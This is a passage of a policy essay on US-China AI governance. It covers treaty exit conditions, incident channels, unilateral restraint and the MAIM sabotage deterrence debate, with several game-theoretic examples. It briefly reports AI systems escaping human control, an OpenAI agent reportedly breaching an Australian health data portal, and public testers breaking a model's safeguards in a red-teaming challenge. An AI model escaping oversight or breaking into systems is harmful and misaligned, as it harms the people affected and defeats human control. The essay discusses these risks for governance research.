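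Finke thinks the size of the lead affects the ranking because a wider lead lets the parties insist on accuracy at the expense of verifiability and precedent. Presumably a country with time to spare can more easily accept a condition that is hard to check. He says this depends on the leader caring most about reducing risk, and American officials have given little sign that they do. A government that cared most about staying ahead would probably put sovereignty first.

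Finke does not combine his criteria into a ranking of the conditions themselves. He gives each condition a grade on each criterion:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition, so the limit stays until all agree to end it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
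| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties set the conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Only progress in safety and resilience is graded high for accuracy, but nobody can yet say how much progress would be enough. Finke describes one attempt to measure a small part of that progress. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had used the first test as its exit condition would have relaxed the limit too early.

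He therefore recommends keeping the limit for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to specific measures. Finke reverses the order by putting the limit before the research into ending it.

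If members failed to agree, the limit would expire under Finke's plan but stay in place under MIRI's. Under Finke's plan, a government that expected to win the race afterwards could therefore refuse every proposal and wait. Its companies could spend the last year preparing, a risk that Finke raises for any fixed date. Under MIRI's plan, loosening the limit takes the consent of both the United States and China, so either could hold the other to it long after the danger had passed. Both governments would have to consider this before adopting the limit.

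### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026 and discussed AI around each of them. Around the May summit, Bessent promised a protocol on non-state actors. The September summit in Washington produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet that Berkowitz (2026) described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

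China and the United States both confirmed the AI communication channel, according to New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). In China's account of the talks, Xi also told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*.

Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council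 official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

The third summit took place in Shenzhen in November, days after the new American chip controls. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Their understanding about human involvement in military decisions did not appear in any written statement, VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

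Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be, or when or how they would be put in place. His words suggest an arrangement between the two countries only.

None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become. The MIRI draft describes a hypothetical path from today's diplomacy to a full treaty. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders jointly rule out certain uses of AI. In the second, they open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs. They negotiate a ban on training above a threshold only in the third stage. The November understanding and the incident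 channel resemble parts of the first two stages, but the two governments have not announced that they will exchange such reports or warnings.

### Why a limit among a few might not last

Very few states today could break a limit on frontier training. As training gets cheaper, more states will be able to, and binding every capable state will come closer to binding every state.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI worry about this too. They point to sudden drops in the compute a model needs, on top of the steady threefold yearly fall. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another drop of that size could come with little warning. If the trend ran for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

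They use this as an argument for restricting research, but it also supports wide membership. Coalition members can refuse to ship chips to an outsider, but they cannot so easily keep a published method from it or stop its scientists from finding a better one. A ban on research therefore needs a government willing to enforce it wherever capable researchers live.

Open-weight models add to the problem. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B and train it further. A treaty could prevent its members from releasing new models, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Sixteen H100 chips running at top speed would take about ten weeks to perform the 10²³ operations that MIRI would allow for further training. An outsider not bound by the treaty could exceed that limit with a slightly larger cluster. It would still be a long way from training a new frontier model, so open weights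 weaken the coalition's control over chips without removing it.

Developers could also move to escape limits. The MIRI draft covers the case of a company in one country that hires a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third, and makes each state responsible for the part on its own territory. This works only if all three states have joined. A national government can also discourage relocation on its own. On 20 November Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU. He did not connect the penalties to any limit on AI, but they would make it harder for developers to escape one.

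These leaks all take time. Frontier training still needs more chips than an outsider could easily gather in secret, so the United States and China could adopt a limit now and expect it to work for a while. It is much less certain that they could keep it for the decades MIRI has in mind. By then they would need either the cooperation of many more states or the willingness to use force against them.

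### Who writes the rules

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects to rules written by a few states. He criticizes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their regulation of AI, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Amodei treated universal participation as a later goal. Ryan replies that a biological weapon designed with AI's help, or a system that escaped human control, would not stop at the coalition's borders.

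He thinks a closed coalition would fail in two ways. It could not verify that developers in the countries it had shut out were behaving safely, and it would lack legitimacy, because people are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic.

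Rich countries without frontier developers are exposed as well. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not entitle Australia to be told about another such breach.

Ryan's first objection is much weaker against a coalition that includes China. The United States and China host nearly all frontier development, so an agreement that opened both to inspection would cover most of the present danger. His second objection is stronger against the MIRI draft than against the essay he was criticising. Under the draft, the American and Chinese governments could amend the treaty for every member by agreeing with each other. Other members could make recommendations, which the Council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. Inspectors could visit a suspected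 site at short notice only if the whole Council approved, so the United States and China could each block a visit to their own territory, which no other member could do.

Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly start working out how to verify limits on frontier AI before the next large advance in capability. He would give the most exposed states a central role in setting testing standards. A body with a wider membership than any one coalition would have the power to certify dangerous systems and restrict them. His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, which the nuclear powers designed for rivals as well as friends. The treaty is a somewhat imperfect model because its terms are unequal.

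China has also argued for governing AI through the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, supports creating an international AI institution within the UN framework. The initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

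These proposals favour universal membership, but they would not cap what anyone may build. The right to develop AI even conflicts with a universal limit, because the MIRI draft would take that right from every state that stayed out. The clearest statement so far from states without frontier developers is a 2024 General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, which China proposed, more than 140 countries co-sponsored, and the Assembly adopted by consensus. Its sponsors were asking for better access to the technology, not a cap on it. They might still accept a limit, but they would probably want something in return, as non-nuclear states did when they received a promise of peaceful nuclear technology.

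China supports the UN but has also negotiated with the United States alone. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff cited in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### The trouble with waiting for everyone

The usual objection to requiring every state to join is that it gives each one a veto. Any government could delay the limit, including one with no AI industry and nothing to lose from the delay. It could demand payment for its signature or hold out over a quarrel unrelated to AI. The treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force after three decades because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

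Such a quarrel obstructed the Group of 20, an association of large economies, in October 2026. Its foreign ministers met in Atlanta and ended without a joint communiqué, largely because of the war between Russia and Ukraine, as The Rio Times reported in *G20 Talks Done, Miami Summit Is Next Test* (2026). The American hosts issued their own summary, which covered energy, food, supply chains and shipping. If twenty or so members cannot agree on a non-binding statement, there is little reason to expect 193 states to agree soon on a binding limit.

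G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and China will attend, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). They are unlikely to agree on a limit on AI. When Trump announced the summit in 2025, he said the agenda would include "eliminating burdensome regulations" and "pioneering new technologies", TRT World reported in *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* (2025).

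The veto reply works against anyone who would do nothing until every state agrees, but it does not answer Ryan, who calls coordination among democracies a beginning and wants wider talks to start early. A government could accept his criticism and still sign a limit with one rival first, as long as it gave later members a real say in revising the rules. The MIRI draft lets the Council admit new members, but only if all existing members consent.

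Starting with two states still leaves two vetoes, and at present those are the ones that matter.

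## The views that restraint need not wait for an agreement

Two groups that agree on little else argue that limiting AI capabilities does not require a rival's consent, so the rival has no veto. One group wants a government to limit its own developers first, whatever its rival does. The other expects governments to stop each other's most dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them, so neither has to trust the other's promises.

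### A danger to whoever builds it

The simplest argument for restraint before rivals agree to it is that a sufficiently powerful AI system might escape the control of the state that built it. In that case, a rival's recklessness gives other states reason to fear its project but does not justify starting another.

Some people in the opposite group share this fear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that developers are especially likely to lose control when AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. They add that even a country's allies would have reason to be alarmed if it tried this. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that an American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both the United States and China.

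Whether this justifies going first depends on whether a country's own project would add to the danger from its rival's or replace it. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese project has a 20% chance of ending in a loss of control and a more careful American one has a 10% chance. If both go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss of control is 28%, compared with 20% if the Americans stayed out. But if the Americans finish first and can then stop the Chinese project, the chance falls to 10%. Racing could also make the Americans less careful. If it raised their risk to 20%, finishing first would not reduce the chance of a loss of control.

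The argument holds even if China has no intention of stopping, but it assumes that racing would not stop China's project. Evidence that the first country to finish could safely prevent others from building would therefore weaken it, as would evidence that a developer could reliably control systems much more capable than its own staff. The argument also covers only systems that endanger their builder. A model that finds software vulnerabilities and stays under control gives its owner an advantage, and a government that gives it up still has to worry about exploitation by rivals.

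### A first step that invites another

A government might also go first in the hope that its rival will follow. The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for this during the Cold War and set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A government announces that it intends to reduce tension through a series of steps of its own.
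2. Before each step, it says publicly what it will do and when, and invites the rival to respond in a way of the rival's choosing.
3. It takes the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing, and in a form that the rival can check.
4. It continues for some time without a response, because a suspicious rival will at first look for a trick.
5. If the rival responds, the next steps can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists just enough to restore the earlier position.

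No step may cost the government its ability to defend itself, which for Osgood meant above all the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The United States might announce that its AI developers would have to report their largest training runs from March and, from June, wait 30 days before using a new model to build its successor. China could respond with a similar wait or with another step, such as giving access to foreign inspectors. If China did nothing, the American wait would stay at 30 days. That is much shorter than a lead of several months, so the United States could stay ahead even if China took advantage of the wait.

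Because the rival chooses its own response, the two governments don't have to agree on what counts as comparable restraint. This looser exchange resembles Keohane's diffuse reciprocity and has the same weakness, since a rival can respond with gestures without giving anything up.

Osgood's method assumes a rival that keeps building mainly out of fear, so it suits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. Part of its appeal is that a government can find out which kind of rival it has at fairly little risk. Silence after one step would mean little, because Osgood expected it. If China responded to several visible steps only by speeding up, that would count heavily against the method. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which is mildly encouraging, but these were companies adopting a form of inspection, and neither promised to slow down.

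### Slowing the followers too

A leading developer that slows down may also slow the developers behind it, because they distil its models and read its research, and some may steal from it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney judge that China could very likely steal a current American model if it wanted to, and they offer this as a reason to doubt that any country will get far ahead. If American developers built less, there would also be less to steal. Delaying a model's release would not have the same effect, since a thief can take an unreleased model.

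This argument depends only on how much the rival copies, not on what it wants, and researchers have tried to estimate the amount of copying. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate through an American slowdown, the argument would fail. DeepSeek's R1 already gives some reason for doubt, because a follower with good ideas of its own can keep improving while the leader waits. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that DeepSeek built the model for considerably less than American frontier models cost, and that its developers credited advances in algorithm design, among other things.

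### Promising not to use an advantage

A rival might fear what the winner of an AI race would do to it more than it fears losing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure a government that expects American AI to threaten its survival. By "restraint" they mean not using powerful AI to threaten other governments' survival, so most of the commitments they consider would limit how the United States uses such a system but leave it free to build one. They recommend reassurance for America's own sake, because a government that thought it was about to lose its sovereignty might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

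The attack Patell and Guest fear could come even if the danger was imaginary. To threaten a nuclear power's survival, the United States would need a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure that AI can provide one. But foreign governments may believe that it can, and they may not distinguish American companies from the American state. After Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

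Patell and Guest use a simple game to show why promises are hard to believe. The American government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The government signals restraint, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the United States gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose an aggressive government would gain V by using the advantage, and has arranged to lose m if it breaks its promise not to. It will keep the promise only if m is at least as large as V. Since V might be world dominance, m has to be enormous. Paying m in advance doesn't help, because the government is then left with V − m if it attacks and −m if it doesn't, so it still attacks. An aggressive government would therefore be willing to pay to look restrained and then wait for a chance to attack.

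A state that breaks its word usually loses some of its reputation, but that may be a small penalty here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other governments normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation. Even sincere officials cannot bind their successors, as Jervis noted, and they may change their own minds once dominance is within reach.

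The commitments that Patell and Guest consider range from ordinary policy to engineering that nobody has yet done:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Training does not reliably make models follow them, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo it.
- Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike and to report covert action promptly. Current exceptions might let a president keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.
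- The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.
- Engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or that stop working inside a rival's borders.
- An automatic switch could cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike.

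The chips held abroad come closest to solving the problem in the game, because the United States would lose them only if it broke its promise. But computing power that looks huge now might be trivial to a country with much better AI, which might also be able to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today. Even modest measures could backfire, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might make people think such weapons were close.

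The United States could also guarantee that its systems would lack the most threatening capabilities, but this is among the hardest promises to prove. A rival would have to be convinced that every system it knew of lacked those capabilities and that there were no secret systems. Even then, a permitted system might help design a forbidden successor.

Imperfect promises may still be enough, because the rival is weighing them against a war. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival should attack only if the chance of losing its sovereignty is greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from that loss. If the loss would be twice as bad as the war, the threshold is 50%. To reach it, the rival has to think it likely that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it. A rival that put each of these at 60% would put the overall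 chance at about 22% and would hold off even without a promise. Promises therefore matter most to a rival already close to the threshold.

This strategy assumes that a rival would attack out of fear and that evidence can calm that fear. If a rival kept preparing to attack American AI projects after the United States had made commitments that required real sacrifices, that would be evidence against these assumptions. There may be little such fear at present. Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, writes that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this could change if a single threshold appeared that confronted one side with strategic defeat.

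### Threats in place of promises

Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They start from the same fear of a dominant rival but do not trust reassurance. They argue that no great power would allow another to gain sole control of superintelligence, so each would sabotage any rival project that came close. Powers that expect this sabotage have little reason to try. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

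Each side would watch above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which a very large number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. Intelligence agencies would track a rival's chips, data centres and scientists. A government that expected a recursion could begin by covertly degrading training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

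The scheme can start without a treaty because a saboteur doesn't need its target's agreement or honesty. It only has to find the project and damage it. The target need not know who was responsible, because the aim is to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is practical because frontier training uses hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most laboratories have lax security. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond to an American bid for superintelligence much as the United States would respond to theirs.

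Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper does not separate predicting what governments will do from recommending what they should do. Delaney later broke the prediction into claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then another 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because Delaney treats the claims as largely independent while noting that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

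### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

In his article for AI Frontiers, Arnold mainly objects that governments cannot see each other's progress well enough. The United States might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. It might also miss a new model design that needed few chips. Senior American officials said that R1 had surprised them, which suggests that watching hardware is not enough. Better spying would create another problem, since an agent who can judge how advanced a project is can probably also steal from it.

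If a breakthrough led to superintelligence within days, a rival might learn of it too late, and a government that feared this might attack on weak evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. They also say that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. But this second point holds only if governments would sabotage each other anyway. If they otherwise wouldn't, adopting MAIM could lead a government to attack a rival's data centres because it misread a chip order.

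MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points to a circular dependency in the plan. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give a government the leverage to demand inspections, but the government can't credibly threaten to punish a forbidden project until it can recognise one, and it needs inspections to do that. It could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the hidden project, but that threat would be much more dangerous.

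### Red lines that nobody visibly crosses

The automation of research happens gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a leader could advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war. MIRI adds that developers can reach a forbidden capability without aiming for it. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can keep improving it after training.

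Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Early, mild acts of sabotage could also show a rival where the line is. The power grid is a rather favourable example, though, because everyone notices a blackout, whereas outsiders may not notice when AI systems go from doing half of a laboratory's research to doing most of it.

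A domestic rule could make unilateral restraint easier for a rival to see. Amodei's proposed wait between models would give the rival a definite date to watch for, provided it could check that developers were complying. MIRI would set limits much earlier, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Governments can observe these activities more easily, but limiting them would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

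### Whether sabotage would stop a project or start a war

If sabotage only delays a project, a government that believes world dominance is at stake may accept the delay. MIRI thinks delay is the likely result, because developers can return to a saved copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay also draws on war games in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides usually continued, but more slowly, and the essay's author had yet to see a game in which sabotage halted AI development. War games are weak evidence, though there is even less evidence from real governments.

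A government might therefore have to threaten much more than a determined rival's AI to frighten it. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack is risky. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China might consider this a worse risk than American superintelligence.

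The RAND researchers also doubt that the threat gives a rival any reason to stop, because halting its own project would leave it about as badly off as having the project sabotaged. It might as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the rival towards less alarming methods and force it to spend money on protection, and that refusing all talks and fortifying its data centres would reveal its intentions. They don't believe that a state facing such a response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. But the benefits they describe would mostly slow and steer a determined rival, whereas the paper originally claimed that no power would dare to try.

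Mazarr thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM needs both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their scheme relies on pre-emption but say it should be judged on the features of AI, not on how closely it resembles nuclear deterrence.

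The disagreement leads to opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to put them far from cities and avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a race, so that sabotage remains possible and kills fewer people. Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, and would hide, disperse and defend the American data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. Amodei's plan to protect model weights from theft would block some of the spying that MAIM depends on.

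For threats to replace an agreement, the rival has to believe them, remain vulnerable to attack, and prefer a slower project to a wider war. It would count against the theory if a rival kept up its pace despite repeated sabotage, or if a government discovered automated research abroad and did nothing. In 2025 MIRI asked why governments were not already making such threats, and in 2026 Mazarr found that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms. This is weak evidence against the theory, since its supporters can say that no project has yet come close enough to provoke an attack.

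A government could start making threats without a treaty, but it would probably want one before it had to carry them out. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also agree to limit its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown, because attacking while racing ahead itself would invite escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and that a believable threat could persuade governments to accept both.

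## What an unmatched limit would cost the state that adopts it

Jervis argued that a state that can survive exploitation does not have to guess what its rival will do. Whether a country can reasonably limit its AI developers when its rivals do not therefore depends on how much it would lose by falling behind and how much the limit would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each decide whether to race or to restrain their developers, and that each would lose 100 in an AI catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both race, 8% if only one does and 2% if neither does. If there is no catastrophe, a country that raced alone gains G, and the other loses D.

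When G and D are both 5, a country can expect these results:

| | Rival races | Rival restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −10 | −3.4 |
| Restrain | −12.6 | −2 |

The −12.6 is the expected payoff from an 8% chance of losing 100 and a 92% chance of losing 5. A country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival races or restrains itself, so this is an assurance game. A country that can't tell what its rival will do should restrain itself only if it thinks the rival is at least 65% likely to do the same. If D were 20, that threshold would be 92%.

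Raising G to 8 and leaving D at 5 turns the example into a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races alone now expects −0.64, which is better than the −2 from joint restraint, so racing is the better choice whatever its rival does. If G and D are both 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does. It gives −9.84 instead of −10 if the rival races, and −2 instead of −6.16 if the rival shows restraint.

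Restraining alone is worthwhile if the fall in risk multiplied by the loss from catastrophe exceeds D multiplied by the chance of no catastrophe. Here the loss from catastrophe is 100 and the risk falls from 10% to 8%, which reduces the expected loss by 2, so D has to be below about 2.2. Racing alone against a rival that had stopped raises the risk from 2% to 8%, which adds 6 to the expected loss, so a country would be tempted to do it only if G exceeded about 6.5.

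D is an expected loss because falling behind might not matter much. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and domination by a rival would be half as bad, a 4% chance that falling behind leads to domination makes D equal to 2, and a 10% chance makes it 5. That difference is enough to change whether a country should restrain itself alone. Bauschard's example of a Chinese lead that would matter is the ability to launch cyberattacks that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. Someone who thinks such a gap is unlikely will estimate a low D, while Amodei's fear of military domination implies a high one.

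People also disagree about how much restraint would reduce the risk. An American who trusts American laboratories might think that stopping them would reduce it only from 10% to 9.5%. Unilateral restraint would then be worthwhile only if D were below about 0.55.

### More racers, and what they know about each other

A race can have more than two participants, and they may not know how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

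Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Let n be the number of teams, s a team's level of safety, e the enmity between teams, and µ the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or more enmity between them,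 and more precautions when skill matters more.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because two teams that know they are close will cut corners to beat each other. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. This resembles Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. But in the model, halving the enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead does, and with two teams, halving the enmity reduces the 42% in the table to 23%.

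If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams to the race can reduce the danger. Only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

The result about knowledge concerns what teams know about each other's strength. The model has no agreement whose terms anyone could check, so the result is not an argument against letting foreign inspectors into laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. The teams in their model also choose only once, so none can promise restraint now and go back to racing if a rival cheats.

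### When a leader and a follower can make a deal

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two sides that can respond to each other many times. Both accumulate knowledge over time without knowing when the next discovery will come. Some discoveries harm both sides when someone first deploys them. The side that reaches transformative AI first benefits greatly, and the other is left worse off.

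The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the follower stays out of the most dangerous research. The follower then avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, and the leader has less reason to rush. Stafford and Trager compare this offer to the promise of civilian technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They find that the size of the lead determines whether such a deal is possible. If small advances in AI bring little benefit on their own, a leader can persuade a follower to stay out as long as the follower is far enough behind. If small advances are more valuable and the prize for finishing first is also large, the follower must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. When the prize is large, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap is "neither too large nor too small". This is compatible with Bessent's claim that China talks because the United States is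 ahead, but a larger lead would not necessarily produce a better agreement.

Paying the follower to stop doesn't work as well as sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays a lump sum, the follower can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that it no longer needs to pay, and a follower that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a reason to keep honoring the deal.

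The United States is trying to share less with China. Chinese developers get part of what such a bargain would offer them by copying American models, and they haven't promised any restraint in return.

### How far China is behind

How much the United States would lose by adopting an unmatched limit depends on how much of its lead the limit would use up. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. At the end of 2025, Epoch scored DeepSeek-V3.2 at about 145 on its capabilities index and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154.

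Measurements from 2026 conflict on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To the US Faster Than Before*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the opposite trend, judging DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a model eight months older. The Decoder added that the centre probably has its own political agenda.

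By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap might reach nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips and American laboratories had made their models harder to copy.

A government considering a delay needs to know how much time separates its country's best models from a rival's. Test scores can make this gap look much smaller, because a few points near the top of a test can take months to gain. The Next Web (2026) reported a finding by Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart.

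Some past claims that China was about to catch up were premature. In April 2025, Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would probably match American model capabilities that year. On Epoch's index, every frontier model up to the end of the year was still American. Heim correctly expected the United States to keep its advantage in total compute.

The usual estimates of the American lead also measure something slightly different from what a slowdown would use up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. An American government considering a pause would need to know the forward-looking gap. The two are equal only if China can cover the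 same ground as fast as the United States did, and it might be slower without new American models to learn from.

### How much of China's progress depends on American models

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress started with its 16-to-1 compute ratio, which includes the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It calculated from the past relationship between compute and capability that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

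80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens the effect of copying to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figures are consistent if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. A 16-to-1 ratio is four doublings, so each would be worth about three and a quarter months, and copying would make up for two of them.

The estimate is sensitive to the compute ratio. The defence publication War on the Rocks gives the United States roughly three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. At three and a quarter months per doubling, that ratio would predict a lead of about seven and a half months with no copying, close to what Epoch observes. The ratio between laboratories is probably better to use, since not all of a country's chips go to its frontier developers. Still, counting chips differently could remove nearly the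 whole effect of distillation from the calculation.

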